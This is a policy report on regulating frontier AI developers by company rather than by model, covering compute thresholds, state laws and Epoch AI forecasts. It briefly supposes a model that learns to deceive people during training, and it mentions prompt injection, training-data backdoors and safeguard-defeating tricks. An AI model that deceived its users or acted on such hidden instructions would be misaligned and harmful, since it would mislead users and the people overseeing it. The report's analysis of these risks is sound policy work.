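# Regulating Frontier AI Companies Rather Than Models

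## What does it mean to regulate an AI company rather than its models?

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing the most capable artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. In the United States, it is so far mostly state law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive framework by November 2026, according to the CBS News article *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

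A law regulating frontier AI needs a rule for who must obey it. Lawmakers can base that rule on AI models, usually on the amount of computing used to train them, or on companies, usually on their revenue or spending on AI research. The two approaches overlap considerably because large companies build most of the large models, but they cover different sets of developers and lead to different obligations.

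### Frontier models, training compute and FLOP

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behavior depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. A developer trains a model by running it over enormous quantities of text or other data while computers gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time.

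In ordinary use, then, the set of frontier models changes over time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses a slightly broader definition that includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests.

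The state laws use a fixed number instead. California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This legal definition can differ from the everyday meaning. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on how to define frontier AI, distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a set level of risk, and they point out that the second category will in time include models far behind the state of the art. The same is true of a fixed compute threshold, which can also miss a model that ranks among the best but took less computing to train.

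The line measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a decimal point. Sexton suggests picturing an abacus and counting how many times the beads move.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, a round figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Ten thousand such chips running in parallel without pause would take about 116 days. So a developer that crosses the threshold needs either a very large computing facility or the money to rent one.

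The statutory unit, FLOP, is a total number of operations. It is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which means operations *per second* and measures a machine's speed. Even careful policy writing sometimes gives the statutory unit as a rate.

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and the Trump administration has since revoked. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives part of the reasoning, which is that the most capable models at the time were trained with 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so any model above 10^26 would clearly have exceeded what was familiar. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

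Lawmakers count the operations used in training because capability tends to rise with training compute, and because a developer can estimate the total before training begins. The institute describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### Why lawmakers want to cover only a few developers

The case for singling out the frontier begins with the possibility that a model more capable than any before it could have dangerous abilities its own developer did not foresee. California's legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems as risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the current ones all reserve "catastrophic risk" for events on the order of 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

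Few developers can build systems that might do this, and compliance costs money. A giant company can assign a safety report to a dedicated team, but the same report might take a ten-person startup much of a year. California's legislature says it wants to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." A compute threshold partly achieves this automatically. When Toner and Fist wrote, the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so small developers fell well below any threshold set at that level.

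Older laws in other fields also base obligations on a company's size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) cites the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its recordkeeping rules, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The general principle is that a company's obligations should be proportional to the risk it creates.

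Leaving the rest out reflects a judgment about where the danger lies now, and that judgment could become wrong. According to the findings in the same California statute, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary.

### What triggers the law, and what its duties attach to

"Regulate the company, not the model" can refer to a law's trigger, the condition that decides whom it covers, or to its duties, what it requires of those it covers. People who debate the idea often confuse the two, but a legislature chooses each separately. In reviewing treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter for finding the models to regulate, and notes that the requirements that then apply often concern an organization's security and governance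 as well as its models.

Two choices with two options each make four kinds of law. The rules in this table are invented.

| | **Duties attach to each model** | **Duties attach to the company** |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trigger** | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test that model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must vet all staff who can reach its research secrets. |
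| **Company trigger** | A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must publish a safety report for every model it releases. | A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must have outsiders inspect its internal security every year. |

Two imaginary developers illustrate the difference between a model trigger and a company trigger. Alder is a startup that spends $400 million a year on AI research. It has trained one model with 2×10^26 operations and five much smaller ones. Birch spends $3 billion a year and has dozens of models, none of them above 10^26. The rules with a model trigger cover only Alder, while those with a company trigger cover only Birch. Neither result is obviously right, because Alder has the bigger model, but Birch has far more resources and may be doing something important that a count of operations would miss.

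The duties can change while the trigger stays the same. If Alder's duties attach to its model, it must test the large one but has no duties for the other five, and the rule doesn't cover a careless employee who leaves with a valuable training method. A duty to vet staff does cover that employee, whichever model the method was for. For Birch, model-level duties could be surprisingly heavy, because a company trigger alone doesn't specify which of its dozens of models matter. A sensible drafter would add a second test to exclude the trivial ones, and that test would probably be about models. A law with a company trigger may therefore still need to define and measure models.

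The company-based approach is usually called "entity-based regulation", a term that covers any rule whose trigger, duties or both attach to a company as a whole. Three of the four cells in the table fit this definition, which partly explains why supporters of the approach can disagree about what it means. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue chiefly for a company trigger, with duties that concern the company's activities as a whole. California's statute combines model-level and company-level duties, requiring a report for each new frontier model and a published framework that extends to internal governance.

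Regulating the uses of AI is a different approach. A rule on AI in lending covers a bank that uses software to score loan applications, regardless of the software's size or developer. A rule on hiring covers an employer that uses AI to screen résumés. Neither rule would bind a developer that had trained the world's most powerful model but not yet used it for lending or hiring. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known American law of this type until the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower statute based on notice, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

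### Four families of threshold

Most triggers are thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places heavier obligations on whoever exceeds it. Their report, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024 and published in June 2025, sorts the quantities a lawmaker might use into four categories.

*Developer-level properties* describe the organization. The report's example is the number of employees, and the precedent it cites is a federal workplace-safety rule that partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Revenue is also a developer-level property.

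*Cost-level properties* describe what went into building a model, such as how much its computing cost. The precedent is the Clean Air Act's permit program, which applies to facilities that emit more than a certain tonnage of pollutants a year.

*Model-level properties* are traits of the finished model. A lawmaker might set a threshold score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, since a model that does well on it could help with cyberattacks. Federal limits on lead in children's products also rely on laboratory tests of the product itself.

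*Impact-level properties* describe what happens downstream, such as how many commercial users a model has. The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes extra scrutiny on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users.

The report classifies training compute as a cost, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan, like most participants in the debate, call it a property of the model. Both descriptions are fair, because compute is an input that a developer pays for and also a figure that belongs to a particular model. A 10^26 threshold counts as a model-based trigger because it applies to that figure.

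Bommasani and colleagues recommend, as a default, choosing the family of triggers that fits the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue will do for sheltering startups, while test results are a better fit for preventing misuse of a dangerous capability. Timing is perhaps the most important practical complication. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it cannot know a model's test results until the model exists, or its user numbers until after release. A law governing how developers handle training data can therefore hardly use test results or user numbers as its trigger, because the data will already have been used by the time anyone can check them.

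The quantity also has to be measurable, preferably by someone other than the company. When companies alone decide whether a law covers them, the law can fail through widespread "null compliance," which the report illustrates with an earlier AI policy in New York.

The report finds problems with using any of the four families on its own. It calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" at present, partly because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount, while a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI would look large. This objection is to "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so it has much less force against a company-level threshold based on AI research spending, which is built around those specifics. The report also says training compute should not be used alone and may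 work best as an initial screen that is easy to apply. It considers test results and downstream impact promising, but not yet practical enough to be the basis of a law.

Legislators have mostly settled for quantities that are easy to count. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that regulatory thresholds tend to rest on computing power, revenue or expenditure. Three state laws follow this pattern by combining a compute test with a revenue test. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, regards the Illinois act as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated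 set.

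## Why might the company be a better thing to regulate than the model?

The argument for regulating companies began as a few paragraphs in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which proposed that governments license private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to join would undergo a yearly audit by one of these bodies and, in return, gain protection from tort suits (claims for wrongful injury) over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

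Ball thought the model was a poor choice for such a body to examine because it changes too quickly. Developers were already updating their models' weights almost every week, and researchers were investigating "continual learning," in which the weights keep adjusting after training. He thought a focus on the company was much less likely to go out of date. Rules for the company could cover all its models, including those it never released, along with its research practices and security.

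A voluntary scheme needs no trigger because companies decide for themselves whether to join, but that choice is also its weakness. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, agreed with the vision of market-driven AI but saw limits to the proposal where AI becomes transformative or national security takes over from commerce. A developer with no customers gains little from protection against lawsuits over customers' misuse. These limits are a problem for voluntary oversight and don't count against regulating the company rather than the model.

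In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan turned the idea into a design for legislation. The design covered only the most advanced general-purpose systems, which they estimated five to ten American firms were building.

### The argument, step by step

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin by noting that experts disagree about which dangers frontier AI will pose, when they will arise and how to measure them. They conclude that the main job of regulation, at least for now, is to gather evidence before serious harm occurs. This is a reason not to regulate models only once they are shown to have a dangerous trait. If a law covered only models with a proven tendency to deceive people, for example, regulators would need evidence of deception before they had the power to collect it, and developers would have a reason not to test for deception, because finding it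 would bring their models under the law.

That is a good objection to a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't apply to a compute threshold, because a developer that uses 10^26 operations meets the threshold whether or not it studies the resulting model.

They also don't think lawmakers should wait until somebody puts the model to use. A model that learns to deceive during training has that tendency before anyone uses it, and customers can do little to detect it and may be its victims. Rules about uses also spread the cost of compliance widely. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have had to complete an assessment, because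 the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A more carefully drafted bill could avoid that result, but it would still leave deception learned during training to the developer.

The remaining choice is between regulating the developer's models and regulating the developer itself. The objection to regulating models is that a model is only one part of what causes harm. Developers combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding, and the combined system's abilities depend partly on how much computing power it gets while running. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already made this point more bluntly in *AI safety is not a model property*, comparing the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

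If a computer's safety depends on what people do with it, the natural target of regulation might be the user. So Ball and Ramakrishnan need a further premise to justify regulating companies: the large developers will build and control most of the widely used systems in which frontier models operate, at least for the foreseeable future. They also point out that American law has regulated corporations for centuries. They therefore favor rules that are triggered by characteristics of the company and impose duties across it.

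### Risks that no single model carries

Several hypothetical cases support the claim that rules about models would miss important risks. In one, a developer discovers an algorithmic secret, an unpublished technique that makes much more powerful models possible, but guards it badly. A foreign state steals it and trains its own models. The theft doesn't change the developer's models, so no test of them would reveal the problem. Regulating dangerous techniques directly would also be difficult, because lawmakers would struggle to describe an algorithm that nobody has invented yet, and the description might help a spy.

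In another case, the developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages its safety systems. Outsiders know little about how well companies guard against this. Bommasani and colleagues list insider-threat detection and access controls among the security practices that leading developers may or may not have adopted. A company might also quietly abolish an internal committee meant to catch such failures.

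A third case involves many small models. A developer can divide a difficult task into pieces and give each piece to a separate AI agent, with dozens or hundreds running at once. Training compute is a bad measure of such a system because it stays the same whether the developer runs one copy of a model or a thousand. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law shouldn't treat the group as safer than one large model merely because each member took less computing to train, though they don't claim that the group is always more dangerous.

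Two models that are harmless on their own might also be dangerous in combination. For example, a highly capable agent might lack dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology that a much weaker model has. A tester could reasonably pass each model on its own, but the agent might help to create a biological threat if it could query the weaker model. Whether that can happen depends on how the developer separates its systems and who has access to them.

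Failures may also spread inside a company. A developer might use a model with hidden faults to build its next model or to watch for intruders, and those faults would then affect work with no obvious connection to the original model. This is a good reason to look at the company as a whole, though different companies' models can also share weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues note that the same trick for defeating a model's safeguards often works on other developers' models.

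*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging an organization's overall risk from one isolated part. It recommends that auditors examine digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many co-authors, so it isn't independent support for the idea, but it shows the idea moving from legislation into a practical plan for inspections. The cases remain thought experiments. They show that a law covering only models would have gaps, but give little indication of how much harm those gaps would allow.

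### What counts as a new model?

A rule about models usually requires developers to disclose information when they release a new model. Someone then has to decide what counts as new, since developers often make a model by fine-tuning an existing one, combining several, or adding different software around them.

A developer might make forty small changes to a model in a year. None of them looks like a new model, yet the December version can do far more than the January version. A strict definition of a new model would require forty reports, most of them pointless, while a loose one might require none.

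Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace this with two duties on the company. At regular intervals, it would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the systems it was training, storing or running, along with the tests and precautions it had used. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm. This second duty would apply whether the company called the decision a release, an update or a new training method.

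This removes the argument about what a model is, but someone must still decide which gains are "substantial," and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new capabilities will remain difficult to detect and measure. The main improvement is that a mistake can be caught later. If a company wrongly treats a change as minor, its next regular report should still include whatever the change made possible.

If companies report quarterly, the government might not learn until the end of March about a capability that emerged in early January. That delay may be acceptable when progress is gradual, but much less so if a company's systems improve sharply within a quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. It therefore proposes periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring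 of whatever changes fastest.

A company-wide approach also simplifies rules about "model specs," documents that describe how a developer intends its models to behave. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, every publicly available model or system would need an up-to-date spec. The developer could write one spec for all of them or several for different products, so the law would not have to define what counts as a separate model.

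Publishing a spec doesn't prove that the models follow it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers describe their processes for keeping models to the spec and report how well they succeed. The processes belong to the company, but success has to be measured on particular models, so a company-wide duty still has to include those measurements.

### Banks and drug makers

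Ball and Ramakrishnan draw precedents from finance and medicine. American law largely regulates banks as institutions, often with requirements that depend on their size, while drug regulation begins with the individual product. They argue that this difference reflects how risk changes over time. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after the drug leaves the factory. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year.

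Finance and pharmaceuticals both have rules for products and rules for companies, but they differ in which kind comes first. Consumer-protection law regulates particular financial products, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. Drug regulators inspect factories because poor manufacturing can spoil a well-tested medicine.

An AI company that runs its models for customers over the internet resembles a bank. It can change the weights, safeguards or monitoring at any time, and its customers may not notice. Attackers also keep finding new methods, such as hiding instructions in a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it (prompt injection), or planting training data that makes the model misbehave when it later encounters a certain signal. A test result from last month is therefore limited evidence of safety today. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on the same system, a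 single failure could disrupt much of the economy even if the model has no special ability to make weapons.

A developer that publishes its model's weights is closer to a drug maker. Anyone can download a copy, and the developer can't recall it. Ball notes in the April paper that monitoring the use of such models is often infeasible and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Inspecting the company later won't change the copies already in circulation. The important decision is whether to publish the weights at all, and the best evidence for that decision comes from testing that particular model beforehand. The problem is worse than with drugs in one respect, because whoever receives the model can modify it.

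Some dangers also come from the model itself. If its weights contain detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen, a tester can look for that knowledge before release, much as a drug maker runs trials before selling a medicine. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that safety may sometimes be a property of the model, but say their argument still holds. It does, as long as company-level duties supplement model tests rather than replace them.

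The bank comparison supports continuous supervision better than it supports the proposed trigger, which is spending on AI research or computing power. A system that everyone depends on is dangerous because of its reach, but a company could spend billions on research and serve few customers, or spend modestly and run a service used across the economy. Research spending makes more sense as a guide to which companies may produce something unprecedented, which is a different worry with no obvious parallel in banking.

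### Company-level duties without a company trigger

Most of these arguments are about which duties a law should impose, and a legislature can choose those separately from the trigger. A law could keep the 10^26 threshold and still require a company to protect its research secrets and report regularly on all its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this hybrid and accept that it would secure many of the benefits they want. They call it a possible "sensible, intermediate step" toward a law with a company-based trigger, but caution that it would keep some of the drawbacks of relying on a property of models.

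California moved considerably in this direction two months after their paper came out. SB 53 has a compute trigger, but covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, several of which concern the organization. According to the text in AGORA, the framework they publish must address the risks of using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The statute also gives these companies some say in when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, but they must explain how they decide.

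The law deals with the hypothetical cases unevenly.

| Risk | Duty that would address it | What SB 53 requires of a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of an algorithmic secret | Protect research secrets | Nothing explicit. The cybersecurity provision concerns unreleased model weights. |
| Sabotage by an insider | Vet staff and monitor internal systems | A published account of how it protects weights from insiders and organizes internal governance, but no express duty to vet staff. |
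| Many small models working together | Assess the whole system | Little, if no frontier model is involved. The law encourages incident reports about other foundation models but does not require them. |
| Two models dangerous only in combination | Assess the combination | Probably an assessment, if a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm. |

The compute threshold causes none of these gaps for a developer that is already covered. The legislature could add research secrets to the cybersecurity provision and extend incident reporting to smaller models without changing the 10^26 figure. The limited treatment of small models was at least partly a political choice. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

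### What remains of the case for a company trigger

A company might build powerful systems entirely from models below the compute threshold, and a law triggered by one large training run would never apply to it, however broad the law's duties. This gap may be small, though, because SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a single run is enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any compute threshold set today.

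If they are right about that, a compute threshold will mostly go wrong in the other direction, by covering more and more companies as training becomes cheaper. A high spending threshold would exclude small developers and let regulators concentrate on a few large ones. This is a solid advantage over a compute threshold alone, but a smaller one over a law that adds a revenue test, as California's does for its heavier duties. Any size test also has drawbacks. *More on SB 53*, a critique of the California bill, objects to imposing different costs on companies engaged in the same regulated activity.

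A company trigger would also avoid some disputes over how to count computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data. Their sample clause, which sets a threshold of $1 billion a year, would instead raise questions about which spending counts as advanced AI research. Accountants may find those questions easier, but they would still need a definition of the technology.

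Giving up the compute test would also mean losing some information. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers used to improve their models mainly by using more chips and energy in training, so a government could track those scarce resources to see who was preparing a larger model and predict roughly how capable it would be. A company's annual budget is a much vaguer signal, since a billion dollars might pay for one enormous training run or hundreds of small experiments.

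Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly reply that this relationship is weakening, while the group of companies at the frontier, and what they spend, will change more slowly than the models do. This was a prediction when they wrote, and the case for a company trigger depends heavily on it, because a legislature that trusts its compute threshold to last can impose nearly all the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan want without changing whom the law covers. Generalist lawmakers should also find company budgets easier to follow than training methods.

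## How do compute and training-cost thresholds go out of date?

Compute thresholds go out of date in two opposite ways. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Chips also get cheaper and budgets grow, so more and more ordinary models exceed it. Both can happen at once because some developers use compute much more efficiently than others.

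A threshold of 10^26 operations is arguably already going out of date, because it covers xAI's Grok 3 but misses R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performs about as well on tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with 3.5×10^26 operations. R1, released a month earlier, took about 3.5×10^24, a hundredth as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score, R1 scored 139.7 and Grok 3 scored 139.1, a difference well within the margin of error.

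### The arithmetic of algorithmic efficiency

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by the same factor. A capability that takes C operations today will then take C/g^t operations in t years. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/27, or about 3.7×10^24, in three years. If g is 6, it will take 10^26/216, or about 4.6×10^23.

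The dollar cost falls even faster because each operation also gets cheaper. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $70 million, using a rental price they call rather optimistic. They also cite a 2023 finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which is a factor of about 1.39 a year. The cost of a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of about 1.39 × g each year. The table applies these figures to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations.

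| Years later | Compute needed, g = 3 | Compute needed, g = 6 | Cost, g = 3 | Cost, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $70 million | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | $17 million | $8.4 million |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 | $960,000 | $120,000 |

Even the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would stop covering this capability after a little over two years at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. A cost threshold of $70 million would have to fall below $1 million within three years to keep covering it, and few legislatures would want to regulate every project of that size. The Institute for Law & AI points out that adding a cost floor to a compute threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, makes a law cover less as computing gets cheaper.

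It is hard to estimate g, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Epoch AI's research index, *AI software progress*, includes a 2026 guide to algorithmic progress titled "The least understood driver of AI progress." Epoch's own scores and compute estimates suggest different values of g depending on which models are compared. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8 and took about 2.1×10^25 operations to train. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131.1 with about 2.3×10^24. Gemma used about a ninth of the compute and scored higher, so g was at least 3. A more recent pair suggests much faster progress. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with roughly a seventh of the compute. At that pace, g would be about 15.

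Comparing single pairs of models is crude, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. A developer that is catching up can also copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, so its savings may exceed what the leading companies achieve on their own. Grok 3 and R1 came out only a month apart, so the hundredfold gap between them reflects differences between developers rather than progress over time. Still, the uncertainty matters for policy because errors in g compound. A regulator that assumed g was 3 when it was 6 would set its threshold eight times too high after three years.

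### Reasoning models and inference compute

The formula above accounts only for progress from doing the same kind of training more efficiently. Since 2024, developers have also changed what they use compute for.

Most of a language model's training compute used to go into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text exist, while leading models were already using around 15 trillion. It also cites press reports that several companies were disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. Developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. This can teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The resulting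 "reasoning models" use more inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was an early sign that a model could fall below a compute threshold and still perform about as well as a much larger one. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, because it was so small. It scored 136.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released five months later with less emphasis on reasoning, scored 137.6.

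Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training (everything after pretraining) with a smaller model. Epoch's rough estimates are 6.6×10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 3.8×10^26 for GPT-4.5. If these are right, GPT-5 fell below the American threshold even though it was more capable than GPT-4.5, which exceeded it. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer in California because it had trained GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 would not have met the statute's definition of a frontier model. Epoch thought that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop in compute.

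Reinforcement learning can at least be added to the total, since it is a form of training. Inference compute is a bigger problem for a threshold because it comes after training and depends on how people use the model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than would normally be efficient usually lets a developer get the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. On this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform as well as one trained with 10^26 if it used enough inference compute.

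That exchange is expensive because the developer pays for the extra inference every time somebody asks a question. A free chatbot could hardly operate that way, but a company might pay for one very valuable answer, such as a better method for training its next model. The supply of computing power for inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

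### How many models will be above the threshold?

Growing budgets cause the opposite failure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run each year from spending on hardware, the price of computing and the length of the run, assuming it would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It then estimated how the other models would be distributed, based on the historical pattern in which a few models use nearly as much compute as the largest and many use far less, and counted those above each threshold.

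The headline numbers are medians, and the model's results vary widely around them. Epoch also ran a conservative scenario, in which spending levels off, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

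These figures cover only "notable" models, those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. They leave out models that companies never reveal, and they treat a base model and its post-trained versions as one. A law that counted each modified version separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. The forecast relies largely on Epoch's data, so it provides only limited independent support for these figures.

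Epoch AI's median projection was that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by 2026, but its published lists include only four with estimates that high: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because developers have stopped publishing the information needed to check it. Epoch's list to June 2026 has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which could plausibly be above the threshold. The real count might be from a handful to a few dozen. The shift to post-training is a reason to suspect that the count is below the forecast's median, at least for now.

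Most of the thirty models could come from the same few developers, in which case a growing count would mean more paperwork for companies that the law already covers. The number of developers matters more for a law's trigger, but Epoch didn't forecast it. Falling costs give some idea of how that number might change. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million would cost about $26 million three years later, which a well-funded startup could afford.

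By 2030, a model just above the American threshold could be unremarkable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models in 2025. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5×10^29 operations, or 5,000 times the American threshold. A cost threshold holds up better because cheaper chips don't push anyone over a limit set in dollars, although growing budgets do.

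### What counts toward the total?

A threshold also becomes harder to apply when developers stop building models in one long training run. Whether a law covers a particular model could depend on how several disputes about counting compute or training costs are resolved.

Fine-tuning is the oldest of these. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case that they knew of. Other companies often fine-tune a finished model many times, and measuring its compute again each time would be burdensome. California and guidance in the EU's AI Act count fine-tuning anyway. Judging by GPT-5, they seem right to do so, because a rule that ignored post-training would now miss much of what makes a leading model capable.

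Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces for training another. The EU's guidance counts the computing used to generate it, which can greatly increase a model's total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, and generating text takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6×10^24 operations. If a model with a trillion parameters had generated all of those tokens, that would add 2×10^25. Including the generated data would move the smaller model from below the EU threshold to well above it.

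Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, raises the further question of whether some of the teacher model's training compute should count toward the new model's total. If none of it counts, a developer can obtain much of a large model's capability from a small training run. Counting all of it would make even a tiny model trained on GPT-4.5's outputs a frontier model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose an adjustment between these extremes, based on a compute saving of up to about ten times, so a distilled model trained with 2×10^25 operations could count as if it had used 2×10^26. New York's law has a separate clause on distillation.

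Failed runs are also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 operations to train a model, discovers a serious fault and starts again with another 6×10^25. It has used more than 10^26 operations in total, but only half of them went into the finished model. Excluding the abandoned run ignores what the developer learned from it. A count for each model also leaves out the smaller experiments that produce algorithmic improvements. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told the AI news site Transformer that companies were putting "a lot of total compute" into experiments to find the best training methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that Grok 4, despite pretraining on more data than any other model, didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

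With continual learning, training would have no end point. A model that started with 8×10^25 operations and used another 10^24 each week would reach the American threshold of 10^26 after 20 weeks, even if its abilities did not change notably that week.

The public can't easily check whether a company that claims to be below the threshold really is. One Epoch dataset lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 operations and another lists it at 3.8×10^26, on opposite sides of the threshold. If developers disclose too little, Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator with access to company records should be able to estimate compute much more accurately.

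### The defense of compute thresholds

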